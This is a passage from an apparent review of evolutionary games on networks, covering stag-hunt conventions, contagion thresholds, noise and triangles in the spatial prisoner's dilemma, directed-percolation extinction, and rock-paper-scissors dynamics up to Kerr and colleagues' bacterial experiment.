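The three players together earn 20 when all hunt stag and 16 when all hunt hare, yet they spend 94% of their time all hunting hare. As K approaches zero, this share approaches 100%, so all-hare is again the only stochastically stable state. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no potential. Two players can take turns switching to the winning reply, gaining with each switch, until they are back where they started. A potential V would have to rise with every switch and still return to its first value, which is impossible.

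The probability formula is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with −V as the energy and K as the temperature. A coordination game under logit updating is equivalent to the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. A payoff advantage for one convention acts like an external magnetic field. If the two conventions are equally good, the square lattice has a critical noise level, which is K ≈ 1.13 when a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. This value follows from the exact solution of the Ising model. In a large population, one convention holds a lasting majority below the critical level but not above it.

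In the stag hunt, V is higher in all-hare than in all-stag by 2 per link, however the links are arranged. A ring and a random regular graph of the same size and degree therefore give the same long-run odds between the two conventions. The arrangement of the links does affect how long the population takes to move from one convention to the other.

### Spreading without mistakes

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) left out mistakes and asked when a finite group of players can convert an infinite network through best replies alone. The answer depends on the share of a player's neighbours that must adopt a behaviour before it becomes the best reply, which is one third for hare. Each network has a contagion threshold, the largest required share at which some finite group can convert everyone.

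| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | 1/2 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 1/4 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 3/8 |
| Branching hierarchy, k neighbours | 1/k |

Hare therefore spreads by itself on a line and on the lattice with eight neighbours, but not on the lattice with four. On the four-neighbour lattice, a player beside the flat edge of a block of hare hunters has only one hare-hunting neighbour and keeps hunting stag, so the two conventions can exist side by side indefinitely. Morris also cites work by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that hare would still take over if every player on an infinite lattice started as a hare hunter with some small probability, because arrangements that let hare spread would exist somewhere.

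The threshold is never above one half. If a behaviour needs more than half of a player's neighbours, every new adopter has more links to adopters than to non-adopters, so each adoption reduces the number of links between the two groups. A finite group starts with a finite number of these links, so it must eventually stop growing. Stag needs two thirds of a player's neighbours, so no finite group of stag hunters can take over any network through best replies. Under copying, however, cooperators did spread in Roca and colleagues' stag hunt, although the cooperators' well-mixed threshold was also above one half.

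### Which networks are slow

Where best replies alone are not enough to spread a new convention, players must make mistakes for it to cross a barrier, whose height is given by the potential V. Suppose everyone has four neighbours and hunts stag. If s players with e links among them switch to hare, V changes by 6e − 8s. V falls at first, so the cluster is likely to dissolve. It can grow without further mistakes only if its members have enough links to one another. The table applies this formula to compact clusters on three networks.

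| Hare hunters in the cluster | Ring | Square lattice | Random regular graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | −6 | −12 | −12 |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| 9 | +18 | 0 | −24 |

On the ring, V falls by at most 10 and then rises steadily, because the cluster's two ends stay the same size as it grows. On the square lattice, V reaches a minimum of −12. The random regular graph has almost no short loops, so each player who joins the cluster adds only one link inside it and two more links to outsiders. V therefore keeps falling until the cluster covers a sizeable fraction of the population.

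Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, proved the general result. At low noise, the wait grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by K. The barrier does not grow with the population on any network where players have positions in a space of fixed dimension and link only to others nearby. On a random regular graph, the barrier grows in proportion to the population, so the wait is exponential in the number of players, even if each has only four neighbours. The exception is when a single adopting neighbour is enough to make the new behaviour the best reply. Ellison's comparison had suggested that small neighbourhoods make adoption fast, but this result shows that the neighbourhoods must also overlap.

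On small-world networks, the time a new behaviour takes to spread through the population depends on how common long-distance links are. Montanari and Saberi added such links to a lattice, with a probability that fell as a power of distance. If the exponent is smaller than the dimension of the lattice, distant links are common and the time grows exponentially with population size. If it is larger, the behaviour spreads much as it does on a lattice, but the time still grows slowly with population size because small, densely connected groups keep the old behaviour longest.

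On the square lattice, adoption can cross a barrier in stages. Four hare hunters in a 2 × 2 block each have two hare-hunting neighbours, so the block is stable. An outsider next to the block loses 2 by joining, while a member loses 4 by leaving. After one outsider joins, the player beside it gains by joining too. Since mistakes that lose less are more common under the logit rule, the block is more likely to grow than to shrink. Ellison (2000) made the general point in *Basins of Attraction* that change is faster when it can proceed by small steps between intermediate steady states.

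This is harder when the new behaviour has a smaller advantage. *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (Young, 2016) gives an example in which two adopters earn 3 each, two non-adopters earn 2 each and mismatched players earn nothing. An outsider loses 3 by joining a 2 × 2 block of adopters, while a member loses only 2 by leaving, so the block usually breaks up before it can grow.

Young also found that the wait has an upper limit that does not depend on population size if every player belongs to a sufficiently close-knit group of limited size. Young measures how close-knit a group is by dividing the number of links inside it by the sum of its members' degrees. Every part of the group must also pass a similar test, so that the new behaviour does not unravel from a weakly connected part. The 2 × 2 block scores 4/16, or one quarter, and the score approaches one half as square blocks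 get larger. In the stag hunt a group must score above one third, which on this lattice means a square block larger than 3 × 3. The groups need not be linked to one another, because each can adopt the new behaviour through its own members' mistakes. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes the same pattern in later research, in which small close-knit groups give an innovation local footholds from which it can spread.

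Random links and hubs speed up an epidemic because a virus needs only one contact to infect someone. But random links slow the spread of a new convention, because a player in a coordination game needs several neighbours to adopt it first, and these links scatter the early adopters across the network. Montanari and Saberi (2009), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, showed that when the new convention's advantage is small, it spreads as slowly on networks grown by preferential attachment, which have large hubs, as on random regular graphs.

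## Noise, extinction thresholds and triangles in the prisoner's dilemma, 1998 to 2006

Mistakes help determine which convention a population adopts in coordination games, and they can determine whether cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma with copying. Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998) replaced Nowak and May's deterministic rule with the Fermi rule, in which K sets the amount of noise, and updated players one at a time. Each player looks at only one random neighbour, so it needs less information than Nowak and May's players did, and it sometimes copies a neighbour who earns less than it does.

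Most later work used the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice with four neighbours per player. The randomness breaks up the frozen patterns of the deterministic model, so on a large lattice the long-run share of cooperators no longer depends on the starting pattern. Each combination of T and K then has a single outcome: everyone cooperates, everyone defects, or the two strategies coexist.

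### A narrow band of coexistence

At noise level K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth report that defectors die out when T is below 0.9520 and cooperators die out when T is above 1.07277. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when T is above 1, so cooperators survive in the dilemma only if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is at most about 7% higher than the payoff for cooperating with one. Other noise levels hardly widen the range of T in which both strategies survive. In *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009) put its outer limits at 0.940 and 1.078 across all values of K.

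Szabó and Tőke's own thresholds were much higher because they kept Nowak and May's self-play, which gives every cooperator an extra point. At K = 0.5, cooperators took over below T = 1.2687 and survived up to 1.6644. Szabó and Tőke also tried eight neighbours with self-play, as on Nowak and May's lattice, and cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at all three noise levels tested. Under simultaneous imitation of the best, by contrast, cooperators could keep invading up to T = 2.

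The lower threshold follows from counting neighbours. Without self-play, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, and each cooperator beside it earns 3. If T is above 3/4, one of these cooperators is likely to copy the defector. The two defectors then earn only 3T each, because each has the other as a neighbour, while the cooperators beside them still earn 3. If T is below 1, one of the defectors therefore tends to switch to cooperation. If the original defector switches, the defector has in effect moved one step.

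Szabó and Tőke called these wandering groups "gangs". Two gangs that meet can merge, and noise occasionally splits a gang or wipes it out. Defectors disappear from the lattice when gangs die out and merge faster than they split. When T is above 1, a pair of defectors earns more than the cooperators around it, and cooperators never take over this lattice completely.

### Colonies and directed percolation

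Near the upper threshold, cooperators are rare and live in scattered colonies that drift, change shape, split, merge and sometimes vanish. Copying cannot create a cooperator in a region that has none, so new colonies can come only from existing ones.

An epidemic from which people recover without immunity behaves in much the same way. In the contact process, a simple model of such an epidemic from 1974, infected sites on a lattice infect their neighbours at some rate and recover at another. Below a critical infection rate, the disease dies out. Physicists place this model in the directed percolation class, named after water that seeps downwards through porous rock and either keeps finding open channels or runs dry. Near the threshold, all two-dimensional models in the class follow the same law, which for cooperators is

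ρ ∝ (T_c − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.583

Here ρ is the share of cooperators and T_c is the temptation at which they die out. Halving the distance to the threshold cuts the share by only a third. To cut the share to a tenth, T must move about 50 times closer to the threshold, so cooperators remain fairly common until just before they disappear. Szabó and Tőke measured an exponent of 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1. At K = 0.5, they found 0.59 and 0.62 for the two thresholds, again within the error of the expected value. The loss of the last defectors at K = 0.1 did not follow the power law. They attributed this to the way gangs' movement and death rates change with T at low noise.

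In the early 1980s, Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured that extinction follows this law whenever a single quantity describes the system, interactions are short-ranged, there is one absorbing state, and there is no special symmetry. The game has two absorbing states, but only the all-defect state matters when cooperators are rare. Villegas and Meloni (2026) point out in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* that the all-cooperate state is unstable for T above 1, since a few defectors can spread through it.

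Because the exponent is shared, researchers can locate a threshold by extrapolating from points that are easier to simulate. Simulations become very slow near extinction, because the time the population takes to settle grows as the inverse of the distance to the threshold, raised to a power of about 1.3. Moving ten times closer therefore makes a run about 20 times longer. In 2007, Szabó and Fáth needed up to several weeks on a PC for an accurate result with 1% cooperators.

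Directed percolation does not predict where the extinction threshold lies. Villegas and Meloni compared a two-player game with a game played only in groups of three, both under the Fermi rule on a triangular lattice. They fixed T at 1.1 and raised S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector, until cooperators could survive, which happened at S = 0.038 in the two-player game and S = 0.262 in the three-player game. Yet the chance that one cooperator's descendants were still present at time t fell as t to the power −0.44 in the first game and −0.45 in the second, and both exponents match directed percolation.

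The exponent is also not evidence that a model describes people, because it reflects how things that are rare and interact at short range die out, whatever they are. Takeuchi, Kuroda and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental realization of directed percolation criticality in turbulent liquid crystals*, measured 12 exponents at the transition between two turbulent states of a liquid crystal, and all of them agreed with the directed percolation class. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, this class is also the predominant one among models of human cooperation.

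Some evolutionary games are exceptions. Roca and colleagues note that cooperators disappear abruptly under deterministic imitation of the best. On random regular graphs, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki found in *Cooperation in noisy case* (2006) that the share of cooperators falls linearly to zero. Populations without spatial structure follow the same law, which fits a network where the branches of a colony seldom meet.

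### The best level of noise

On the square lattice, cooperators need some noise to survive, even though noise blurs the advantage of belonging to a successful cluster. Szabó and Fáth show that when the temptation T is 1.03, cooperators survive only if the noise level K is between 0.0841 and 1.151. Extinction at both thresholds follows directed percolation. This result comes from a systematic study by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), which found that the highest temptation cooperators can withstand peaks at K of about 0.32 and falls to 1 as K goes to zero or to infinity.

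The reason is easiest to see on a tree-like random regular graph with four neighbours, which has a similar optimum, at K ≈ 0.37. When defectors surround a colony of cooperators, a defector at the edge has one cooperating neighbour and earns T, while an established cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3, so the defector is likely to copy it. The new recruit has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. The defectors beyond the recruit have no other cooperating neighbour and earn T, which is more than 1, so at zero noise they never copy it. The colony therefore can't grow more than one step beyond its original members, and the recruits tend to switch back.

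The table gives the chance that a defector earning T = 1.03 copies each kind of cooperator, once it has picked that cooperator to look at.

| Noise K | Copies a recruit earning 1 | Copies an established cooperator earning 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% |

With K = 0.4, the recruit's small disadvantage hardly matters, but the established cooperator's large advantage still does. Defectors beyond the recruit therefore copy the recruit almost half the time, and the colony can spread. With K = 10, payoffs matter so little that established cooperators also lose most of their advantage.

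Szabó and Fáth compare the optimum to coherence resonance, a physical effect in which a moderate amount of noise makes a system's response strongest. Matjaž Perc found a similar peak in 2006 when he kept K very low and added random fluctuations to the payoffs instead, so the mistakes need not come from the copying rule.

Szolnoki and colleagues asked which noise level, K, would spread if players could copy noise levels as well as strategies. Each player had its own K and could copy a neighbour's strategy, K or both, with the same Fermi probability for each. In a run at T = 1.05 with five values of K, only one was left after about 1,000 rounds, and it was close to the value that gives the most cooperation when all players share the same K. This selection works only while both strategies are present. Once cooperators have died out, everyone earns zero, so players copy each other's K at random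 and chance decides which value remains.

### How triangles carry cooperation

The need for noise was surprising because Nowak and May's cooperators had survived without any. Szabó and colleagues traced the difference to the network. They, and then Vukov and colleagues, compared five networks in which every player has four neighbours, so that differences in degree could not affect the result. One was the kagome lattice, in which triangles touch at their corners and leave hexagonal gaps. Another also joined triangles at their corners, but at random.

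| Network | Clustering coefficient | Do overlapping triangles span the network? | Highest T that cooperators withstand as K goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | No | 1 |
| Random regular graph | 0 | No | 1 |
| Square lattice of four-player cliques | 1/2 | No | 1 |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | Yes | 3/2 |
| Random network of triangles | 1/3 | Yes | 3/2 |

On the last two networks, cooperators do best without noise, and the temptation they can withstand falls steadily as K rises. Vukov and colleagues explain the value 3/2 by following three cooperators, players 1, 2 and 3, who form a triangle while everyone else defects. Player 1 also belongs to a second triangle with players 4 and 5.

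| Stage | Player 1 earns | Player 4 earns | Player 5 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1, 2 and 3 cooperate | 2 | T | T |
| Player 4 has copied player 1 | 3 | 1 | 2T |
| Player 5 has copied player 1 too | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The first step happens readily, because 2 is more than T. The recruit, player 4, is then in the same weak position as a recruit on the square lattice or the random regular graph. But here player 5 is linked to both player 4 and player 1, and earns 2T by exploiting them. Player 1 earns 3, so if T is below 3/2, player 5 copies player 1 when it happens to compare their payoffs. All three players in the second triangle now cooperate, and the two recruits earn 2 each, more than the T earned by the defectors next to them. The new triangle is stable and can recruit the next one.

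The second step succeeds only if player 5 starts cooperating before player 4 switches back to defection. Near zero noise, player 4 switches back if it looks at any of its three defecting neighbours, while player 5 has to look at player 1, one of its four neighbours. The triangle is completed before player 4 switches back only one time in four. A failed attempt leaves the first three cooperators as safe as before, and a neighbour can copy player 1 again. If T is above 3/2, player 5 earns more than player 1 after the first step, and player 1 may start to defect as well.

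The four-player cliques show that a high clustering coefficient is not enough for cooperation to spread. Four cooperators who fill a clique earn 3 each, but each has only one link outside it. A player recruited over that link earns 1, while its three partners in the next clique earn T and have no other cooperating neighbor. Cooperation stops spreading there, as it does on the tree. To spread further, it needs triangles that share players with one another all the way across the network.

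Growth also stops where two branches of cooperating triangles meet. A defector between them touches a cooperator from each branch and earns 2T, more than the 2 that cooperators at the tips earn. Such meetings are common on the kagome lattice, but a single growing branch on the random network of triangles rarely runs into itself, so cooperators withstand somewhat more temptation there. At higher noise, triangles no longer help cooperators. Above K ≈ 0.4, the plain random regular graph, which has hardly any short loops, supports cooperation better than the other four networks.

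From these cases, Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperators survive at zero noise only where overlapping triangles span the network. The triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours fit the conjecture. Nowak and May used the latter, so their choice to include diagonal neighbours helped cooperators independently of simultaneous updating. The honeycomb and cubic lattices also fit, since they have no triangles and cooperators die out on both as K goes to zero. A ring on which each player is linked to the two nearest players on each side is an exception. Its triangles overlap all the way round, but as K goes to zero cooperators die out at any T above 1. The rule is still a generalisation from simulations, and the argument for it covers only networks where each player has four neighbours and any two triangles share at most one player.

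The benefit of intermediate noise on lattices without triangles also depends on players meeting in pairs. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, studied a game in which each cooperator pays 1 into a common pot, and the group multiplies the pot by a factor r and shares it equally. With groups of two on the square lattice, an intermediate noise level was again best for cooperators. When each group consisted of a player and its four neighbours, cooperators did best near zero noise, even though the lattice still had no triangles. In these larger groups, two unlinked neighbours of the same player affect each other's payoffs, so sharing a group has a similar effect to the link that would complete a triangle.

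### From single players to clusters of nine

Simulations give results for particular values of T and K, but they do not by themselves show which features of the pattern matter. Szabó and Tőke therefore also used a series of approximations, in which they tracked larger and larger clusters of players and estimated the rest. Comparing these approximations with the simulations shows how much of the neighbourhood a theory must include.

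The mean-field approximation tracks single players, and thus only the share ρ of cooperators, as if the population were well-mixed. Defectors' average lead over four games is then 4(T − 1)ρ, and the Fermi rule gives

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh[2(T − 1)ρ/K]

Cooperators die out at any T above 1, as they do under the replicator equation. Raising the noise K only slows their decline, so there is no coexistence and no optimal noise level.

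The pair approximation also tracks how often each combination of strategies occurs on two linked sites, and uses these pairs to estimate how often larger patterns occur. For example, it estimates the probability of three cooperators in a row as P(CC)²/P(C), where P(CC) is the probability that two linked players both cooperate and P(C) is the share of cooperators. If 20% of players cooperate and 60% of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperate, P(CC) is 0.12 and the estimate is 7.2%, compared with 0.8% under the mean-field approximation. The pair approximation therefore allows for clusters, and it does predict coexistence.

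At low noise, however, the pair approximation greatly overestimates how well cooperators survive. As the noise K goes to zero, it predicts that they survive at any T up to 2, but in simulations they die out above 1. On the tree-like network, a new recruit at the tip of a colony has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones. The pair approximation instead gives each of those three the same chance of cooperating as any other neighbour of a cooperator. For rare cooperators at zero noise and T between 1 and 2, that chance settles at about 60%. A cooperator facing a defector then has at least two cooperating neighbours about 65% of the time, and in those cases it earns more than the defector's T. The approximation therefore predicts that cooperators win most contests at the border, although actual colonies stop growing at their newest members.

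Larger clusters correct this. The table gives the results for the square lattice.

| Cluster | Highest T that cooperators withstand as K goes to 0 | Extinction of cooperators at K = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | No survival above T = 1 |
| Two sites | 2 | Threshold far too high |
| Four sites (2 × 2) | 1 | Sudden jump to zero |
| Nine sites (3 × 3) | 1 | Straight-line decline to zero at T = 1.0661 |
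| Simulation | 1 | Power law with exponent 0.583, reaching zero at T = 1.07277 |

The four-site version is the smallest that reproduces the noise optimum, and the nine-site version comes within 1% of the true threshold. No finite cluster can give the correct law of extinction, because fluctuations extend over longer and longer distances near the threshold. The predicted type of transition also varies with cluster size. In Szabó and Tőke's original model with self-play, the four- and six-site versions gave a linear decline and the five-site version gave a jump. Six sites already require 20 unknowns, and the number grows exponentially with cluster size.

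On the random regular graph, Vukov and colleagues found that approximations using five- and eight-site clusters still gave the wrong answer at zero noise, and only an 11-site cluster showed cooperators dying out. This was surprising because the graph has few short loops, and theorists expect pair approximations to work best on networks without loops, where any two players influence each other along a single path. On the networks of triangles, clusters of three and five sites were enough to give the threshold of 3/2, since they contain the units by which cooperation spreads. The larger clusters on the random regular graph became more accurate as noise rose. In 2006, the pair approximation yielded a simple rule for cooperation under weak selection, the opposite extreme from zero noise.

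A more recent method tracks information that the pair approximation loses. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, sort players by their own strategy and by how many of their neighbours cooperate, which makes ten classes when everyone has four neighbours. They tested the equations on a public goods game under the Fermi rule, against simulations of 100,000 players on a random regular graph. At zero noise, the equations correctly predicted the jumps in cooperation at r = 2.5 and r = 5. At very high noise, they gave a single boundary at r = 5, with defectors winning below it and cooperators above. At low but non-zero noise, the simulations showed a sharp boundary near r = 4 that the equations did not reproduce. Takiguchi and Nemoto attributed this partly to the limited accuracy of the approximation.

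## Rock-paper-scissors on lattices and random graphs, from 1988

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators that would die out in a well-mixed population can survive on a network. Rock-paper-scissors has no overall winner, and the network affects whether all three strategies survive and whether their shares stay steady or oscillate. Biologists took an interest because cyclic dominance might explain how competing species coexist. The side-blotched lizard of California, for example, has three mating strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Researchers often call each strategy the predator of the one it beats and the prey of the one that beats it.

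### Loops that end in extinction

In a well-mixed population, the closed loops of the replicator equation can bring strategies close to extinction. If 60% of players start with rock and 20% each with paper and scissors, the product of the three shares stays at 0.024, and each strategy in turn rises to 60% and falls to about 13%. If the shares start at 90%, 5% and 5%, each strategy falls to 0.9%, which is less than one player in a population of 100.

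Each chance event moves a finite population to a slightly larger or smaller loop, and nothing in the equation moves it back. These shifts add up until one strategy disappears, and then one of the remaining two beats the other. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, showed that two of the three strategies eventually die out, and they estimated the probability that this has happened by a given time. Szabó and Fáth report that this probability depends on time divided by population size, so extinction takes about ten times as long in a population ten times as large.

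The speed of this drift depends on how many players meet at once. *Coevolutionary dynamics of a variant of the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2019) replaces pairs with groups of three, in which two players share a strategy and the third has a different one. This adds a factor of one third to the random fluctuations near the balanced point and makes extinction less likely at any given time.

### The square lattice and the chain

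Tainaka put rock-paper-scissors on a lattice in 1988. In each step, the model picks two neighbouring players at random, and if their strategies differ, the winner's strategy replaces the loser's. Players don't accumulate payoffs, and their other neighbours don't affect the outcome.

On a large square lattice with four neighbours per player, the shares of the three strategies spiral inwards from any mixed start and settle at one third each. Individual sites keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and a strategy typically holds a site for only about two generations. But sites a short distance apart are at different points in the cycle. On a lattice of 4,000 × 4,000 players, Szabó and Fáth found that the resemblance between two sites falls by a factor of 2.7 about every 2.8 sites (the correlation length), so at ten sites apart only about 3% of it is left. A lattice of a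 million players therefore contains many thousands of patches that cycle almost independently, and their swings cancel out in the totals. A 10 × 10 lattice has too few patches for this, and one strategy soon dies out by chance.

A chain, on which each player has one neighbour on either side, gives a different result. The chain divides into domains of a single strategy, and every border between two domains moves towards the prey. Two things can happen when borders meet:

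- If rock lies on both sides of a scissors domain, the two borders move towards each other, the scissors disappear and the rock domains merge.
- If the order is rock, scissors, paper, both borders move to the right. Their speeds fluctuate, so the first sometimes catches up with the second. The scissors again disappear, rock now touches paper, and the new border moves to the left.

Each collision removes a domain and nothing creates new ones, so the average domain grows, and any finite chain ends with one strategy. The average domain length grows in proportion to time raised to the power 3/4, which means it increases 5.6-fold when time increases tenfold. Tainaka's simulations gave an exponent of about 0.8. Frachebourg and colleagues derived 3/4 in 1996 by noticing that the chain also forms larger blocks, inside which all borders move the same way. These blocks grow in direct proportion to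 time. The exponent would be 1/2 if borders only wandered at random or only moved at fixed speeds, so domains grow faster when the two kinds of motion are combined.

The lattice avoids this because it has points where all three strategies meet. Each of the three borders at such a point moves toward the losing strategy, so the pattern rotates and keeps sending out new fronts. Szabó and Fáth call these points vortices or anti-vortices, depending on which way they turn. They appear and disappear in pairs. On a three-dimensional lattice, the vortex centres form strings, which usually close into rings.

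In Tainaka's model the fronts are too ragged for spirals to be visible. Spirals become visible if the update rule favours invasions that shorten the border between territories, which has the same effect as surface tension in a liquid. If the predator wins encounters even slightly more often than the prey, territories stop growing at a typical size, which is larger when the advantage is smaller. With no advantage, they would keep growing, though extremely slowly. Simulations suggest that halving a small advantage removes about a sixth of the vortices when fronts are ragged and about three quarters when surface tension smooths them. The first figure has no theoretical derivation.

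### Random links and random partners

To find out whether the square lattice stabilises the three strategies through its small number of neighbours or its spatial layout, Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák, in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, gradually replaced the lattice's links with random ones while keeping four neighbours for every player. With fewer than 6.7% of the links rewired, the shares still settled at one third. Above that level, the shares rose and fell across the whole population in a regular cycle, which was the same whatever the starting mixture. This is called a limit cycle, and the population returns to it after a disturbance, unlike the loops of the well-mixed equation.

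The swings are easiest to measure on a triangular diagram whose corners represent populations of only rock, only paper and only scissors. The area inside the limit cycle grows from zero at the threshold to 98% of the triangle when all links are random. At 98%, each strategy comes close to extinction once per cycle.

In *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, Szolnoki and Szabó extended the comparison to other lattices and found that the number of neighbours also matters. On random regular graphs of degree 3, the limit cycle covers 75% of the triangle. At degree 6, there is no limit cycle, and the swings grow until only one strategy remains. They expected the same for higher degrees. Their explanation, still a conjecture, is that random fluctuations stop the swings from growing and are strongest when players have few neighbours.

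| Starting lattice | Neighbours | Share of links rewired when global swings begin | Share rewired when strategies die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (two linked chains) | 3 | 21.0% | Never |
| Honeycomb | 3 | About 6.8% | Never |
| Square | 4 | 6.7% | Never |
| Kagome | 4 | About 6.8% | Never |
| Triangular | 6 | About 6.8% | 40.5% |
| Cubic | 6 | 1.0% | 37.8% |

The first threshold depends almost entirely on the dimension of the lattice. All four two-dimensional lattices start to oscillate at about the same point, although the triangular and kagome lattices are full of triangles and the other two have none. Kuperman and Abramson had seen a similar onset of oscillations in an epidemic model and suggested that the loss of clustering was responsible. In rock-paper-scissors, clustering at the onset ranged from 0.0004 to 0.3, so its loss cannot be the cause. This differs from the prisoner's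 dilemma at low noise, where overlapping triangles determined whether cooperators survived. Short paths between distant players are not enough to start oscillations, because in a large network even a very small share of random links, well below the threshold, creates such paths.

Szabó and colleagues also tried random partners instead of random links. The square lattice stayed intact, but in some encounters a player drawn from the whole population replaced the neighbour. This form of mixing is much more powerful:

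| Encounters with a random partner | Outcome on the square lattice |
|---|---|
| Below 2.0% | Shares settle at one third each |
| 2.0% to 17.0% | The whole population oscillates in a limit cycle |
| Above 17.0% | Swings grow until one strategy is left |
| 100% | Neutral loops, as in the well-mixed equation |

Random partners synchronize the local cycles because every region now meets the same mixture of strategies. If rock is common, paper gains everywhere at once. Surprisingly, partial mixing is worse for coexistence than complete mixing. With random partners in 20% of encounters, even a very large population spirals out to the edge of the triangle, whereas a fully mixed population moves outwards only by chance, and more slowly the larger it is. On a random regular graph of degree 3, where the population already oscillates, random partners in 7.9% of encounters are enough to cause extinction.

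In all these networks, every player has the same number of neighbours. Masuda and Konno found in 2006 that on networks with unequal degrees, including scale-free ones, the shares settled at a steady, equal mixture. They also used a different update rule, in which a chosen player invaded all the prey among its neighbours at once, so it is unclear whether the hubs or the rule prevented the oscillations.

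### Which approximations fail

The approximations that theorists use for the prisoner's dilemma also work poorly for rock-paper-scissors. Adding a little detail makes their predictions worse, though adding more improves them.

| Calculation | Square lattice | Random regular graph of degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | Neutral loops | Neutral loops |
| Pair approximation | Growing swings, then extinction | Growing swings, then extinction |
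| Four-site clusters | Shares settle at one third | Limit cycle |
| Simulation | Shares settle at one third | Limit cycle |

The mean-field approximation predicts neutral loops on every network. The pair approximation accounts for the number of neighbours but treats a square lattice and a random regular graph of degree 4 as the same, and predicts growing swings on both. In simulations, the strategy shares stay steady on the lattice and follow a limit cycle on the random graph. The pair approximation's prediction is correct only for random graphs of degree about 6. On the square lattice, it gives a 56% chance that two neighbours share a strategy, but the figure in simulations is 74%. It therefore misses much of the clumping that keeps the local cycles out of sync.

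The failure on random graphs surprised Szabó and colleagues, because the pair approximation had worked well there for a similar three-strategy game. On the square lattice, the four-site version explicitly includes a 2 × 2 block of players, and this is enough to give the inward spiral. For the degree-3 graph, Szolnoki and Szabó compared predictions of how many random partners the limit cycle can withstand. Four-site clusters gave 1.9%, six-site clusters 6.7% and simulations 7.9%. (The 2007 survey instead reports growing swings for the four-site version, and a limit cycle only with six sites.)

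### Helping a strategy feeds its predator

So far each strategy has invaded its prey at the same rate. If rock instead crushes scissors at twice that rate, the balance in a well-mixed population changes. Rock's share is steady when its gains from scissors equal its losses to paper, so paper must be twice as common as scissors. Paper's share is steady when rock and scissors are equally common. The balanced mixture is therefore 25% rock, 25% scissors and 50% paper, so rock has fallen from a third of the population while its predator, paper, has risen from a third.

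In general, a strategy's share at the balanced point is proportional to the invasion rate of its prey:

| Strategy | All rates equal | Rock invades twice as fast | Rock invades half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Paper | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| Scissors | 33% | 25% | 40% |

When rock beats scissors faster, fewer scissors are left to limit paper, which spreads at rock's expense. Slowing rock down has the opposite effect and leaves rock with a larger share than under equal rates. Tainaka illustrated this in 1993 with a three-candidate election in which the mass media support one candidate and the candidate who beats that one gains. Unequal rates alone do not end coexistence. A well-mixed population still follows closed loops, now around the shifted point, and the quantity that stays constant is a weighted product of the shares instead of the simple product.

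Simulations on lattices broadly confirm the effect. Bazeia, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring biodiversity on highly reactive rock-paper-scissors models*, strengthened a species by letting it kill all its neighbouring prey in one move instead of just one of them. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, strengthening A made C the most common species and A the rarest. Strengthening both A and B made C the most common and B the rarest. The well-mixed formula predicts the same rankings, except that it ties A with B in the first case and A with C in the second. The asymmetry also destroyed the spiral patterns that appeared when all three species were equally strong.

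Ecologists call the advantage of the weaker species "survival of the weakest". It makes competitive strength harder to infer from abundance, because the most common species in a cycle may owe its abundance to an aggressive prey. The same indirect effect appears in games where cooperators, defectors and players who opt out form a cycle.

### Bacteria on a dish and in a flask

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr, Margaret Riley, Marcus Feldman and Brendan Bohannan tested whether local interaction preserves a cycle among living organisms. They used three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One produces colicin, a toxin, and is immune to it. The second is sensitive to the toxin, and the third is resistant. Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* explains how the strains form a cycle:

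- Producers displace sensitive bacteria by killing them.
- Sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones, because the mutation that keeps the toxin out also lets in fewer nutrients.
- Resistant bacteria outgrow producers, because they do not bear the cost of making the toxin.

The team grew the three strains together in three environments and moved a sample to fresh food every day. In the first, the bacteria grew on a dish, and the team transferred them by pressing the dish onto velvet and then pressing a fresh dish onto the velvet, which preserved the spatial pattern. In the second, they grew in a shaken flask. In the third, they grew on a dish again, but the team pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

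On the undisturbed dish, all three strains were still abundant after a week, or about 66 generations. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing into producers and producers advancing into sensitive bacteria. In the flask, the producers killed the sensitive strain, the resistant strain then outgrew the producers, and only resistant bacteria remained at detectable levels. The scrambled dish gave almost the same result as the flask, which shows that the loss of diversity came from the mixing and not from the difference between a solid surface and a liquid.

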